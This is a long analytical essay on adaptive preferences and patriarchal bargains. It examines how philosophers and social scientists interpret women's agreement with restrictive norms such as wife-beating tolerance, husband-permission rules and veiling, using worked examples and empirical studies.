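Some defenders of preference-based theories have tried to answer the first complaint by correcting people's preferences before counting them. The economist John Harsanyi counted only "true" preferences, the ones a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and was in a suitable state of mind. The philosopher Richard Brandt counted desires that would survive repeated reflection on the facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Nussbaum argues that both men relied on values they had meant to keep out of their theories.

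She illustrates the problem with videos in which SEWA's members showed other poor women doing brave and unfamiliar things. Women who watched them gained confidence and wanted more for themselves, which seems like a correction of their earlier preferences. But another video could teach women to stay indoors all day. To count only the first change as progress, one must already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good, which neutral fact-checking cannot establish.

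Nussbaum therefore starts with her list of central capabilities and gives desire a supporting role. She thinks a society choosing its basic principles should disregard habitual preferences for going without something on the list, but should consider what women want once they have information, equal respect and freedom from intimidation. These informed desires are never decisive, but they can show that the list is wrong. Nussbaum had given property rights little prominence, and she changed the list after learning how much women in India valued owning land. Informed desires also help to justify the list, partly because people are more likely to keep supporting principles they want, and partly because consulting people's desires is a way of respecting them.

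Her main evidence that these desires are more than another habit is that women who gain the central capabilities don't want to give them up. Women who learn to read enjoy it and wouldn't choose to be illiterate again. The same seems true of women who get clean water or learn to resist violence at home. In Elster's terms, this change in preferences looks like learning. Mill similarly argued that people who have tried both liberty and its absence prefer liberty.

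This evidence is useful because it comes from women who can compare the two conditions. But Nussbaum's chapter also reports research on the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it, and this is a reason to discount some of the evidence. A woman's reluctance to give up a new freedom could partly reflect this effect, as could another woman's reluctance to give up a familiar arrangement. Nussbaum's examples also come largely from self-help groups and government programmes, where she was less likely to meet women who had tried the new life and dropped out.

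Some women do return to traditional lives, leaving paid work for the home or taking up veiling again. Nussbaum replies that they have changed how they live without giving up the right to choose, and that they rarely campaign to take the choice away from everyone. Her example is Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed making it compulsory for all women in Pakistan. In Iran, women who had experienced this freedom did appear to campaign for general restrictions, but Nussbaum thinks it very unlikely that they foresaw or wanted the repression that followed. She may be right, but her claim becomes difficult to refute if she can set aside a counterexample by supposing that the women were misinformed.

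The permission rule is a general restriction of this kind, and the 600 women who agreed with it could include some who have lived both with and without it. A pollster could find out by asking each woman whether she had ever taken a job without her husband's permission, then compare support for the rule between those who had and those who hadn't. The result would still be hard to interpret, since women who defied their husbands probably disliked the rule to begin with. Experiments that give more options to randomly chosen women avoid that problem.

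### Everyone adapts to something

Nussbaum raises the main difficulty for Elster's account with an example from her own childhood. She wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and gave up that ambition when she found that she couldn't achieve it. A man who stops growing at five feet four will usually stop hoping to be a basketball star, and children who wish they could fly like birds get over it. All of them responded to an unavailable option much as the fox did, and are probably better off for it. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), a two-part critique of Elster, also rejects his claim that fitting one's desires to what is possible conflicts with autonomy and rationality.

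The difficulty extends to the women who disagreed with the permission rule. A woman who grew up in a city with a working mother and a feminist teacher also formed her views within limits she didn't choose. If the influence of circumstances discredited an answer, the developers would have to dismiss the 400 along with the 600, and they would have nobody left to listen to. People also don't always have a separate set of wishes that their circumstances haven't shaped. Nussbaum discusses a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a young husband sees that his family's cruelty is destroying his wife and does nothing to stop it. He loves her, but he recognises that generations of social training are as much a part of him as his love is.

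Elster's reply relies on the person's present freedom. If she wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, he thinks necessity can't have shaped her want. This test clears the wife who stays at home although her husband would happily see her at the clinic. But it makes the opera singer's preference as suspect as Jayamma's, since neither was free to have what she had stopped wanting. It may also clear too many people, because a woman can keep the outlook she learned under a restriction long after the restriction has gone.

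Nussbaum distinguishes the cases by what the person has given up. Only Jayamma's adjustment is a matter for public concern, because she had a right to fair treatment at work and nobody has a right to be an opera star. Serene Khader's rival definition also relies on a standard outside the person's own wishes, in her case basic flourishing. Both definitions separate cases that Elster's treats alike, but they do so mainly by applying the standard and rely little on the person's psychology. A woman who believes on religious grounds that a wife owes her husband obedience will dispute the standard, and evidence about how other women came to share her view won't settle the dispute.

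The psychology of adaptation still affects how much a developer can infer from a woman's answer. Suppose the developer starts with even odds on whether the permission rule serves a particular woman well. Without adaptation, perhaps 80 per cent of the women whom the rule served well would agree with it, and only 20 per cent of those whom it served badly. Her agreement should then raise the developer's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent. But if living under the rule leads most women to accept it whether or not it serves them well, the two figures might be 62 and 58 per cent, and her agreement would raise the estimate only to about 52. So if the developer is sure that the women have adapted, their agreement is weak evidence that the rule serves them well, but it isn't evidence that the rule serves them badly.

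## What, if anything, is wrong with an adapted preference

Evidence that a woman has adapted her preferences makes her answer a less reliable guide to her interests. Many philosophers also think the preference itself is defective, some because it isn't really her own and others because it is bad for her. A few deny that anything is wrong with it.

A single case helps to compare their views. A woman of thirty-five has been married for twelve years to a man who hits her. A cousin in another town has offered her and her two children a room, but she has turned it down. She says she did so because she couldn't feed the children without her husband's wages, and because she believes a wife should keep her family together whatever her husband does. An interviewer reads her a statement that Kilgallen and colleagues used in Tanzania, that a woman should tolerate beating to keep her family together,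 and she agrees with it.

### How she came to hold it

Most moral philosophers call a person autonomous when she acts on motives, reasons or values that are her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, procedural theories hold that whether a preference is autonomous depends on the thinking behind it, and usually on whether the person has reflected on it critically. Any preference can count as autonomous under these theories, including a preference for obedience.

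Marilyn Friedman applies a theory of this kind to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious or moral norms about marriage. If those norms are what the woman "really cares about", Friedman considers her decision autonomous. She accepts that people living under coercion are less reliable judges of what they care about, but doesn't think coercion makes such judgement impossible. She accepts that staying may leave the woman less able to run her own life in future, but autonomy is only one value, and the woman may rank it below others. Friedman treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and considers this woman autonomous enough for her choice to count as her own, though less autonomous than a woman who rejects such norms altogether.

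The wife's belief about keeping families together could pass Friedman's test if she has thought about it and still holds it. Her worry about wages is different because it concerns what would happen if she left. She could reflect on that worry for years and conclude that she has to stay, even though she hates staying.

John Christman tests a preference by asking whether a person who considered how she came to have it would feel alienated from it, meaning she would judge it badly or recoil from it. Suppose the wife remembers her mother and aunts telling her that good women don't leave. If she thinks they were right to teach her that, she passes. Paul Benson objected to an earlier version of this test. He argued that people absorb some norms so deeply that they wouldn't have resisted learning them even if they had been aware of it at the time. His example is a successful eighteen-year-old student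 who regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and who spends a great deal of time and money trying to get it. She judges her upbringing by the standards it gave her, so she finds nothing to object to, and the same could be true of the wife.

Andrea Westlund looks instead at how a person responds to other people's challenges. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One will listen to criticism and answer it, even if it never persuades her, and the other won't. On Westlund's account, only the woman who is willing to answer is autonomous. A practical advantage of this test is that an interviewer could partly apply it by asking a woman for her reasons. But a woman who has thoroughly absorbed an oppressive norm may be very good at defending it, so critics think that this test, too, counts as autonomous many of the cases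 that originally worried feminists.

### What the preference is for

Natalie Stoljar responds to such cases with what she calls the "feminist intuition", that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity can't be autonomous. On this view, the wife's belief that she has a duty to put up with beatings isn't autonomous, however carefully she has thought about it. Khader (2020) notes in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that some philosophers, including Stoljar, see a woman who endorses wifely submission on reflection as proof that autonomy requires more than reflection. Others conclude from the same case that a traditional life can be autonomous.

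Anita Superson writes about "deformed desires", desires people acquire under oppression for the things that oppress them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places her close to Thomas Hill, who thinks a person who chooses subservience makes a moral mistake about her own worth. Hill's example is the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job, and he does nothing similar for her. When she does form wishes of her own, she counts them as less important than his.

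The battered wife is making the mistake Hill describes if she thinks her safety matters less than her husband's temper, because she is then failing to treat herself as his equal. But she may instead believe that marriage binds both spouses for life, and that a man with a violent wife would have to stay too. She would then be holding herself to a demanding rule that she applies to everyone. We can think the rule is terrible without thinking she undervalues herself, and she would give the same answer to the survey in either case.

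A more general worry is that judging autonomy by the content of people's preferences leaves little room for them to govern their own lives badly. Most of us think a man who gambles away his savings can be acting both autonomously and foolishly. If no woman can autonomously hold certain views about marriage, then calling a woman who holds them non-autonomous adds little to saying that she is wrong. But the label can have serious consequences, because respect for autonomy is the usual reason for not making people's decisions for them.

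In later work, Stoljar shifts focus to the woman's circumstances and argues that a person is autonomous only if she could break oppressive norms without losing anything. On this view, the wife lacks autonomy because she would lose her husband's wages, even if she reasons exactly as a rich woman in the same marriage would. Khader objects that this kind of theory leads to bad advice in an unjust world. If we treat autonomy as an ideal and encourage the wife to live as she could in a fairer society, we may be encouraging her to leave with two children and no money. And if all women in her position lack autonomy, officials lose one of their main reasons for not overriding their choices.

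Khader wants to keep that restraint for practical reasons. Officials often can't foresee how an intervention will affect the people it is meant to help, but those people usually can. For example, if the police arrest the husband without consulting his wife, she may lose his wages and then her home, which belongs to his parents. Overriding women can also strengthen the belief that they are poor judges of their own interests. When a woman resists a badly designed scheme, its designers can learn from her resistance, but they won't if they attribute it to her upbringing.

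### What the preference does to her

Khader's own definition moves the fault from the woman's autonomy to her well-being. She set it out in her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which the philosopher Ann Cudd reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A preference is adaptive in Khader's sense if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
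2. The person formed it under conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

Khader calls harmful adaptive preferences "inappropriately adaptive preferences", since not every adjustment to circumstances does harm. Unlike Elster, she doesn't require the process to be unconscious or irrational, or the person to think less of what she can't have. She also avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, so as not to portray the woman as a mere victim of them.

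The wife's preference for staying clearly meets the first condition, since the beatings threaten her health and perhaps her life. It meets the second if she formed it while she was poor or already afraid of her husband. The third requires predicting whether she would change her mind if she had a secure income and a home of her own. Her refusal of her cousin's spare room is weak evidence that she wouldn't, because the room offered her much less than that.

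*Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) questions the optimistic assumption behind such predictions, that people will naturally move away from subordination and towards flourishing unless someone imposes something on them that prevents it. If some women would remain in subordinate roles even in good circumstances, Khader's third condition excludes their preferences, however harmful those preferences are. The definition would then cover only preferences that outsiders have some hope of changing, which is convenient for an aid agency but less satisfying as an account of what is wrong with adapted preferences.

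Khader spends less time defining flourishing than explaining how observers misjudge it. She describes three mistakes, all of which an observer could make about the battered wife.

One mistake, which Robeyns also lists, is "psychologizing the structural", or treating a limit on someone's options as a fact about her mind. The observer sees that the wife has stayed for twelve years and infers that she wants this marriage, although nobody has offered her a safe flat and a job.

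Another is misidentifying imposed trade-offs. Flourishing has many parts, and circumstances can force a person to give up one to keep another. Khader's example is a woman who risks exposure to HIV because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband. An observer might think that she doesn't care about her health or can't stand up for herself, when in fact she accepts the risk to keep her income and physical security. Cudd finds the example odd. She suggests that physical security could be what matters most here, in which case the woman is choosing the lesser evil, since she might die of HIV later rather than of starvation or assault sooner. Either way, it would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't value her health.

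Khader also warns against confusing difference with deprivation. Suppose the wife lives with her husband's parents, covers her hair and hands her earnings to her mother-in-law, who runs the household budget. An outsider who has heard about the beatings may see all of this as part of the same oppression. Some of it may be, but the wife could reasonably value the shared household and still want the violence to stop. An adviser who urged her to give all of it up at once would probably lose her trust.

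### Working it out with her

Perfectionism in philosophy is the view that some ways of living are better for people whether or not they want them. Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism because outsiders and the women concerned work out together what the better life would be. The outsiders start with a conception of flourishing that she keeps vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can accept it. It might include little more than safety and health. They then talk with the women about what this would mean in their own lives and what prevents it.

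A support worker might begin by asking the battered wife what she would like to be different. She may say that she wants the hitting to stop and her children to stay at school, and that she would leave if she could take them somewhere permanent. In that case her preferences need no correcting, and the support worker's job is to find housing. Khader thinks that when a choice is rational in the circumstances, outsiders should change the circumstances and leave the preference alone.

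The conversation may also show that the wife looks after her interests in some parts of her life and neglects them in others. Khader argues that people with adaptive preferences rarely stop wanting what is good for them in every part of life, and she criticises Nussbaum, Sen and Superson for suggesting that they do. A woman who thinks she must put up with beatings may still hide part of her wages to pay for her daughter's schooling, and a support worker can build on that. Cudd agrees that such people neglect only some of their interests but doubts that the three ever overlooked this.

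More seriously, Cudd thinks Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about what would be kind or effective. Telling women to abandon parts of their culture may well be wrong or useless, but it doesn't follow that the preferences they formed in it are autonomous. Cudd also thinks Khader's account makes women more dependent on outsiders than Khader intends. If their autonomy isn't the problem, they have nothing to improve in their own thinking, and the remedy has to come from somebody else.

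Khader's later work suggests how she would respond to the first criticism. She argues that "autonomy" is a philosophical term of art that theorists use for particular purposes, such as limiting paternalism. Since feminists have conflicting intuitions about women like the submissive wife, she thinks they should choose the conception of autonomy that best serves those purposes. This is a good reply if the dispute is about how to use a word. It is less convincing if Cudd means that oppression has damaged some women's ability to think for themselves, because that is a factual claim and could be true even if it doesn't serve those purposes. Khader could answer the charge of dependence by saying that she regards oppressed people as especially good at seeing what is wrong with the institutions around them. They may lack money or power and still be the best judges of how to use whatever they get.

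Khader and Cudd also disagree about earnings. Khader argues that a higher income doesn't empower a woman unless it improves her life, and mentions women whose husbands become more violent when their wives earn more. Cudd replies that this makes the victim a hostage to other people's violence, and that the answer must be to raise women's incomes and reduce domestic violence together. A development agency that could afford only one of these would still have to ask a woman in this situation which she needed first.

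The method has most trouble with a woman who takes part in the whole discussion and still puts something else above her own flourishing. The wife might hear about a good shelter and say her vows matter more than her safety. Khader admits such cases are difficult for her. Cudd suggests looking at how such a preference harms other people by reinforcing oppression. If the wife tells her daughter that good women put up with beatings, the daughter's safety is also at stake, and the mother can't waive that for her.

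### The best of bad options

All these accounts assume that the preference needs some explanation beyond the woman's circumstances. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that it usually doesn't. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information. A person can therefore prefer something she doesn't long for or has never heard of. On this definition, the fox preferred the grapes all along, since he jumps for them once he can reach them. He had only stopped craving them, which was sensible while they were out of reach.

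Vasanti, whom Nussbaum used to illustrate adaptation, is Baber's main example of a woman who stays with a violent husband. Baber reconstructs her ranking from best to worst:

1. A home and basic necessities, with no beatings
2. A home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings
3. No home or necessities, and no beatings

Vasanti wrongly thought her first choice was unavailable, so she took her second. When she left, her own family took her back, contrary to custom, and she then had a home without violence. Baber concludes that only her information had changed.

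Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose Vasanti values the three outcomes at 100, 40 and 0, and thinks there is a probability *p* that her family will take her in. Staying is worth 40 to her. Leaving is worth:

100 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 100*p*

So she should leave only if *p* is above 0.4. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that her family will take her in, leaving is worth 10 and she stays. Once they agree to take her in, leaving is worth 100 and she goes. Her values are the same in both cases. She stayed because she doubted that her family would take her in, so an observer who inferred that she didn't mind the beatings would be wrong.

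Baber treats Nussbaum's other cases similarly. Jayamma would take a better job if anyone offered her one, and nothing suggests that the women in Andhra Pradesh liked dirty water before the government programme arrived. Baber's example of a real change of preference is the bank employees held hostage in Stockholm in 1973, who rejected help from the authorities and went on defending their captors after their release. Baber thinks such changes are rare, and finds it insulting to tell poor women that they have deformed preferences when what they lack is money and decent public services.

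Baber's account fits the wife's worry about wages very well but fits her belief about marriage less well. Baber allows that a person may act against her preferences because she accepts a moral code that requires it, perhaps without knowing of any other. The wife might prefer to live safely with her cousin but feel bound to stay. Baber's evidence that many women don't know of other codes is that education and household wealth are the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating. However, educated and wealthier women tend to have better options as well as more information, so this pattern doesn't show that information explains their views.

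Such a theory risks explaining away every apparent counterexample. If the wife turns down a safe home, we can always say that she didn't know enough, or that duty kept her from choosing what she really preferred. Baber avoids this by accepting that some fully informed women may prefer to live under a code that subordinates them. But she can't then say that such a woman would be better off without the code, and Nussbaum's complaint about purely subjective measures applies again. It is also unclear how much a woman must learn about other ways of life before she counts as fully informed.

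In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey also denies that adaptation is the real issue. He argues that we shouldn't revise our theories of well-being or justice just because some preferences are adaptive. On his view, whatever troubles us about such a case needs an explanation that also applies to preferences that aren't adaptive. The beatings would be just as bad for a woman who had grown up rich and free and then come to think that wives should endure them. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues similarly that many, though not all, of the preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

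### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

The word "preference" covers several things in this debate, and some of the disagreement comes from running them together. Cudd raises the problem when she asks why Khader calls a preference adaptive if the woman has merely made a reasonable choice in bad conditions. We can separate four things that might have adapted in the battered wife:

- A belief: she thinks that her cousin would send her home within a month.
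- A choice: she stays.
- A desire: she used to long to leave and no longer does.
- A value: she thinks that a wife should keep her family together.

The wife's belief, choice and value can change independently, and they call for different kinds of help. Her cousin can correct the belief with a promise, and a secure income might change the choice. Neither would necessarily affect the value, which she may want to discuss with someone she trusts, or not at all. Baber is most persuasive about beliefs and choices, while Stoljar and Superson are mainly concerned with desires and values. The survey statement about tolerating beatings is meant to measure a value, though the wife may answer it by describing her choice.

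Ordinary people seem to find the wife's position easier to understand than some philosophers do. *Adaptive Preferences* (Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues, 2023) surveyed lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought she had adapted, and tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. This is close to Friedman's view and goes against the idea that any such attitude must be irrational or not her own.

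The respondents also showed some tendency to blame the woman. This is a reason for caution about the finding that they saw her as free, because people who want to hold someone responsible have a motive for thinking that she could have done otherwise. The respondents' judgements varied with their gender and politics. They did not vary when Chakrabarty and colleagues changed the story's cultural setting, so there was no sign that people thought a woman less free because she came from another culture. The study used only one story, and a popular view of autonomy could be mistaken. But the results do suggest that Stoljar's intuition is less widely shared than the name "feminist intuition" might imply.

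The accounts would lead a researcher to read the wife's "agree" differently, and to follow it up with different questions:

| What is wrong with the preference | How to read her "agree" | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|
| She hasn't reflected on it properly | As her own view, if it survives reflection | Her reasons, and how she answers objections |
| Its content is oppressive | As a view that isn't autonomous, however she reached it | Whether she was stating her own view or the local rule |
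| It conflicts with her basic flourishing | As a possible sign of harm, and a reason to talk to her | What staying gives her, and what she would want in better conditions |
| Nothing, if she is making the best of bad options | As weak evidence of what she would choose if she had more options | What she would do with money and a safe place to live |

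## Support as a bargain for security and status

On Baber's reading, Vasanti made the best choice she could see at one point in her life. But a rule that greatly disadvantages a wife at twenty may benefit her at fifty. In *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti (1988) used this change to explain why women often support rules that put men in charge. She called women's obedience in return for protection a patriarchal bargain, though she was uneasy about the word "bargain" because it usually suggests a deal between rough equals, and women are the weaker party in this exchange.

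### From bride to mother-in-law

Kandiyoti's main example is a type of household that she calls classic patriarchy. She finds its clearest cases in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East, and South and East Asia, and she presents it as a simplified model that no actual family need fit exactly. A woman's position in such a household changes as she ages:

1. Her parents marry her off young into a household headed by her husband's father. She has no real claim on her own father's land, and her dowry goes to her husband's family. She must obey the men and the older women, especially her mother-in-law.
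2. She has sons, which is the only way she can secure a place in the family.
3. Her sons marry and bring their wives home. They support her in old age, and she now has authority over their wives.

By the third stage, she has good reasons to enforce rules she once suffered under. One of the 600 women in the invented country might be a widow of fifty-five who lives with her son and his wife. If her daughter-in-law takes the clinic job, the widow loses help in the house, and the young couple may soon be able to afford their own place. She tells the pollster that wives should ask their husbands first, a rule that helps keep her son at home. Kandiyoti adds that older women have an interest in discouraging romantic love between their sons and daughters-in-law, because they want their sons' first loyalty.

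The widow may not have calculated any of this. Kandiyoti thinks women who expect to inherit authority come to accept the system thoroughly, and that these bargains shape how women see themselves from childhood. If the pollster asked the widow for her reasons, she might talk about decency and respect and never mention the housework.

### Adding up a lifetime

Some invented numbers make the incentives easier to see. Suppose that the first 15 years of marriage cost a woman 2 units of well-being a year, compared with life in a society without these rules. The next 15 years, with grown sons and daughters-in-law, bring her 3 units a year:

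15 × (−2) + 15 × 3 = −30 + 45 = +15

Over her whole life, she comes out ahead. But the second half depends on her sons, and some women have no sons or have sons who neglect them. If sons support their mothers only half the time, the average result is:

15 × (−2) + 0.5 × (15 × 3) = −30 + 22.5 = −7.5

The arrangement breaks even when sons are reliable two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose that the country abolishes the rules for everyone, and that sons are reliable only half the time. A new bride gains 7.5 units on average. A woman who has just finished her 15 hard years has already given up her 30 units and can't get them back, so she loses 22.5 on average. She has reason to oppose a reform that would help a bride in the same house, even though the arrangement leaves the average woman worse off.

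The sum leaves out several things. People usually care less about distant rewards than near ones, and at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year the +15 becomes about −6. Part of the older woman's gain is also the younger woman's loss, so the total for one life can't show whether the system is good for women as a group. A bride also can't choose the baseline, which is a society without the rules. If she refuses to obey, she may end up with no home. If that meant a loss of 3 units a year for 30 years, staying (−7.5) would still be far better than leaving (−90). And a girl whose parents marry her off at fifteen hasn't agreed to any terms. It is also doubtful that authority later in life can make up for beatings the way a gain of 3 makes up for a loss of 2.

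### When the return disappears

Classic patriarchy depends on older men controlling land, animals or capital. When markets or poverty weaken that control, sons leave home earlier and men can no longer keep their wives out of paid work. Young wives escape their mothers-in-law, but older women who submitted to their own mothers-in-law never get the authority they expected in return. Kandiyoti cites Margery Wolf's figures on suicide among women in China, where the rate had been highest among young women, especially new brides. From the 1930s, the rate rose sharply among women over 45, which Wolf linked to sons' new freedom to choose their own wives. Much else was changing in China in those decades, so the figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

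Women who fear such a loss may try to hold men to their obligations, and they strengthen their claim by keeping their own side of the bargain. Kandiyoti suggests that this is why some women who have to work outside the home veil more strictly than before. It may also help explain why many Iranian women welcomed Khomeini's calls for them to stay at home, since he implicitly promised that men would take more responsibility for women. She sees something similar in the United States. As American men began to leave the breadwinner role from the 1950s on, some women fought for equal incomes and others tried to bind men more closely to their families.

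A wife who lives on her husband's wages could reasonably worry about a campaign against the permission rule if she thinks husbands who lose their authority will stop paying the bills. But she may be relying on a promise nobody enforces. In a Bangladeshi village study that Kandiyoti discusses, almost a third of widows headed their own households and struggled to live on low and uncertain wages. Men's authority there had a material basis, but only custom obliged them to support women. A woman who defends the rule for the sake of protection gives good evidence that she wants protection, but much weaker evidence that she gets it.

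### Complying without accepting

Many economists now model the household as a bargain among members with separate interests, rather than treating it as having a single set of preferences, as they long did. What each member gets depends partly on how well he or she would manage if the family broke up. A wife with no land or wages would manage badly, so she has a strong reason to go along with her husband. Agarwal (1997), in *"Bargaining" and Gender Relations*, argues that a woman who complies may not accept the norm. A wife could ask her husband's permission every time and still think the rule unjust. Similarly, a mother might have her daughter undergo genital cutting because she expects it to affect the girl's marriage, while wishing that it didn't.

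*Minds of Their Own*, by the philosopher Uma Narayan (2002), criticises two stereotypes of women who follow restrictive customs. The "prisoner of patriarchy" obeys only because others force her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" believes in every part of the custom. To show what both leave out, Narayan describes how Pirzada women, from a Muslim community in India, viewed the burqa. Many complained that it made them faint in hot weather and caused them to trip into drains, and they joked that it made them look like water buffaloes. They also knew that seclusion had limited their schooling, and called themselves "frogs in a well". But many thought of the burqa as part of who they were and would have felt uncomfortable without it. Some liked being able to go out quickly in their old housework clothes, or to slip off to the cinema after telling their husbands they were going to the bazaar.

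Narayan describes such a decision as choosing a bundle of things a woman wants and things she doesn't, when she has no power to separate them. A woman answering a survey question about the burqa, or about asking a husband's permission, can usually only say yes or no to the whole bundle. The pollster in the invented country could learn more by asking about its parts, for instance whether a husband should support his wife even if she takes a job without asking him. A woman who agreed with both that and the permission rule would show that her support for the rule doesn't depend on the money.

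Narayan opposes using the police to stop women veiling, and asks readers to imagine officers chasing women who wear makeup and making them scrub their faces. To limit state coercion, she would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious mental impairment or outright coercion by others, even under heavy social pressure. Very few choices fail this test, so passing it is weak evidence that a custom is good for women. She favours widening women's options through education, employment and legal rights.

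### Mothers-in-law in Uttar Pradesh

In *Curse of the Mummy-ji*, Anukriti, Herrera-Almanza and colleagues (2020) studied the relationship between wives and their mothers-in-law, which is central to Kandiyoti's account. In 2018, they surveyed 671 married women aged 18 to 30 in 28 villages in the Jaunpur district of northern India. All had at least one child, and about two-thirds lived with their mothers-in-law. Each woman was asked to name the people in the district, apart from her husband and mother-in-law, with whom she discussed health, fertility and family planning. Thirty-six per cent named nobody. Only 14 per cent were allowed to go to a health facility alone.

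Women who lived with their mothers-in-law had about 20 per cent fewer such confidantes in their village than other women, and about 37 per cent fewer outside their own household. They were also 44 per cent less likely to be free to visit nearby friends or relatives alone. Living with a father-in-law made no significant difference to the number of confidantes, which suggests that older women do much of the enforcing.

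These are correlations, and Anukriti and colleagues note that conservative husbands may be more likely to live with their parents. To reduce this problem, they looked only at households where the father-in-law was present. Divorce is rare in that generation, so if the mother-in-law was absent, she had almost certainly died. The gap in confidantes outside the household was larger in this group, which makes it more plausible that the mothers-in-law caused it.

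Isolation appears to have harmed the young wives. Anukriti and colleagues estimate that having one more confidante outside the household raises a woman's chance of having visited a family planning clinic by 67 percentage points, from 30 per cent among those with none. That would bring the figure to 97 per cent, so the direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size.

The mothers-in-law seem to have had particular aims, since the gap was larger when they disapproved of family planning, wanted more children than the daughter-in-law did, or wanted her to have more sons. This fits Kandiyoti's view that sons are a woman's most important resource. But a mother-in-law might want grandsons because she thinks large families are good, not because she is thinking of her own old age. About a quarter of the women whose mothers-in-law disapproved thought that worry about the side effects of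 contraception was one reason for the disapproval. A sharper test of the bargain would be whether older women who depend on one son are stricter than those who have land or a pension.

### Veiling and contact with outsiders

Some women may accept a visible restriction to escape others. Aksoy and Gambetta (2016), in *Behind the veil*, looked for this in survey data from Turkey, Belgium and 25 Muslim countries. Among women of average religiosity, those with more education, better jobs or more contact with non-Muslims veiled less, as modernisation theories predict. Among highly religious women, those with the same advantages veiled more. Aksoy and Gambetta conjecture that going out into mixed company puts a devout woman's reputation at risk, and that the veil protects it, either by helping her keep to her own standards or by showing her community that she does.

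The University of Oxford's *The veil worn by Muslim women 'may signal that they ARE integrating'* (2016) also reports, in its breakdown by country, that highly religious single women in the Muslim countries tended to veil more than similar married women. The single women may have been thinking of future husbands, who value piety in a bride. The Belgian evidence is weaker than it looks, because the survey measured attitudes to veiling in public and didn't record who veiled.

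The economist Carvalho (2010) had already worked out a mathematical model in which veiling is highest when people from very religious communities mix in very secular settings. In a later version of the model, the religious cost that a woman expects from being in a given place is:

*p* × (1 − *v*) × (*r* + *R*)

Here *p* is the risk that she will do something her religion forbids, *v* is how much she veils (from 0 to 1), *r* is her own religiosity and *R* is that of the people around her. Suppose *r* and *R* are both 3, and the risk is 0.1 at home and 0.4 at work. Without a veil, her expected loss is 0.6 at home and 2.4 at work. Veiling halfway (*v* = 0.5) reduces that loss by 0.3 at home and 1.2 at work, so she has more reason to veil if she takes a job.

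But *r* and *R* enter the formula only as a sum. A devout woman with indifferent neighbours (5 + 1) and an indifferent woman with devout neighbours (1 + 5) would veil equally, although the first would do so mainly from conviction and the second mainly to gain approval. A researcher needs separate measures of *r* and *R* to tell them apart.

In *Veiling and the Economic Integration of Muslim Women in France*, Jacquet and Montpetit (2026) tried to separate the two using a 2008 survey that included 3,003 Muslim women. Personal religiosity accounted for a third of the variation in veiling that their model could explain, more than twice the share explained by the women's religious surroundings. They found no sign that the religious benefits of veiling were greater for women who worked or studied, although the model implies they should be. Women who always veiled were about 22 percentage points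 less likely to be working, looking for work or studying than similar women who wore no religious symbol.

This seriously challenges the view that veiled women in France are mostly satisfying their families. It challenges the Turkish findings less, because French employers often penalise the veil, so wearing it there can make a job acceptable to a woman's relatives but can also stop her from getting or keeping one. The measures of women's surroundings in France were also rough, such as the share of North African immigrants in the neighbourhood and the size of nearby mosques. A woman who attends religious ceremonies to please her mother would have counted as personally religious. On Turkey, The Society Pages (2017) summarises research by Aksoy that gives more weight to social expectations.

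Other recent work also raises doubts about veiling as a strategy. University of Oxford's *Religious markers reduce perceived trustworthiness in Muslim-majority country, study finds* describes a Turkish experiment in which more than 2,000 adults each judged six photographs of strangers. Headscarves and beards often made the strangers seem less trustworthy, even to highly religious people. A veil therefore doesn't seem to earn a woman general trust, though it could still reassure a family that knows her well. *The Veil in the Abrahamic Faiths* (2026), which uses data from ten Middle Eastern countries, associates veiling with the rise of fundamentalism and unveiling with its decline. On that view, researchers who described veiling as a way of coping with patriarchy were partly observing the influence of a religious movement.

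### Can the idea be wrong?

An obvious objection is that one can read a bargain into any behaviour. One could say that a woman who obeys is getting something in return, and that a woman who rebels was offered bad terms. A developer can't learn anything about the 600 women from an explanation that fits every outcome.

If a woman's support is a bargain, it should end when the terms change. A woman who supports the permission rule only because she needs her husband's wages should stop supporting it soon after she has a secure income of her own, and sooner than a woman who has adapted to the rule. A quick change alone wouldn't prove that she had been bargaining, because a woman who had misjudged her neighbours' views might also change her answer quickly. But that woman would change it after learning what her neighbours thought, and her income could rise without her learning that.

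Kandiyoti offers some evidence by comparing regions. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, she writes, wives pay most of their own and their children's expenses, so they have little to gain from depending on a husband. When an irrigation scheme in Gambia gave land and credit only to men, wives refused to work the new rice fields without pay, and their husbands had to pay them or lend them a plot. The wives acted as though they had no bargain worth protecting. Yet most of the countries where a majority of women accept some reason for wife-beating are also in sub-Saharan Africa. Women can evidently insist on being compensated for their labour and still endorse a harsh norm about marriage, so their economic position can't fully explain their support for such norms.

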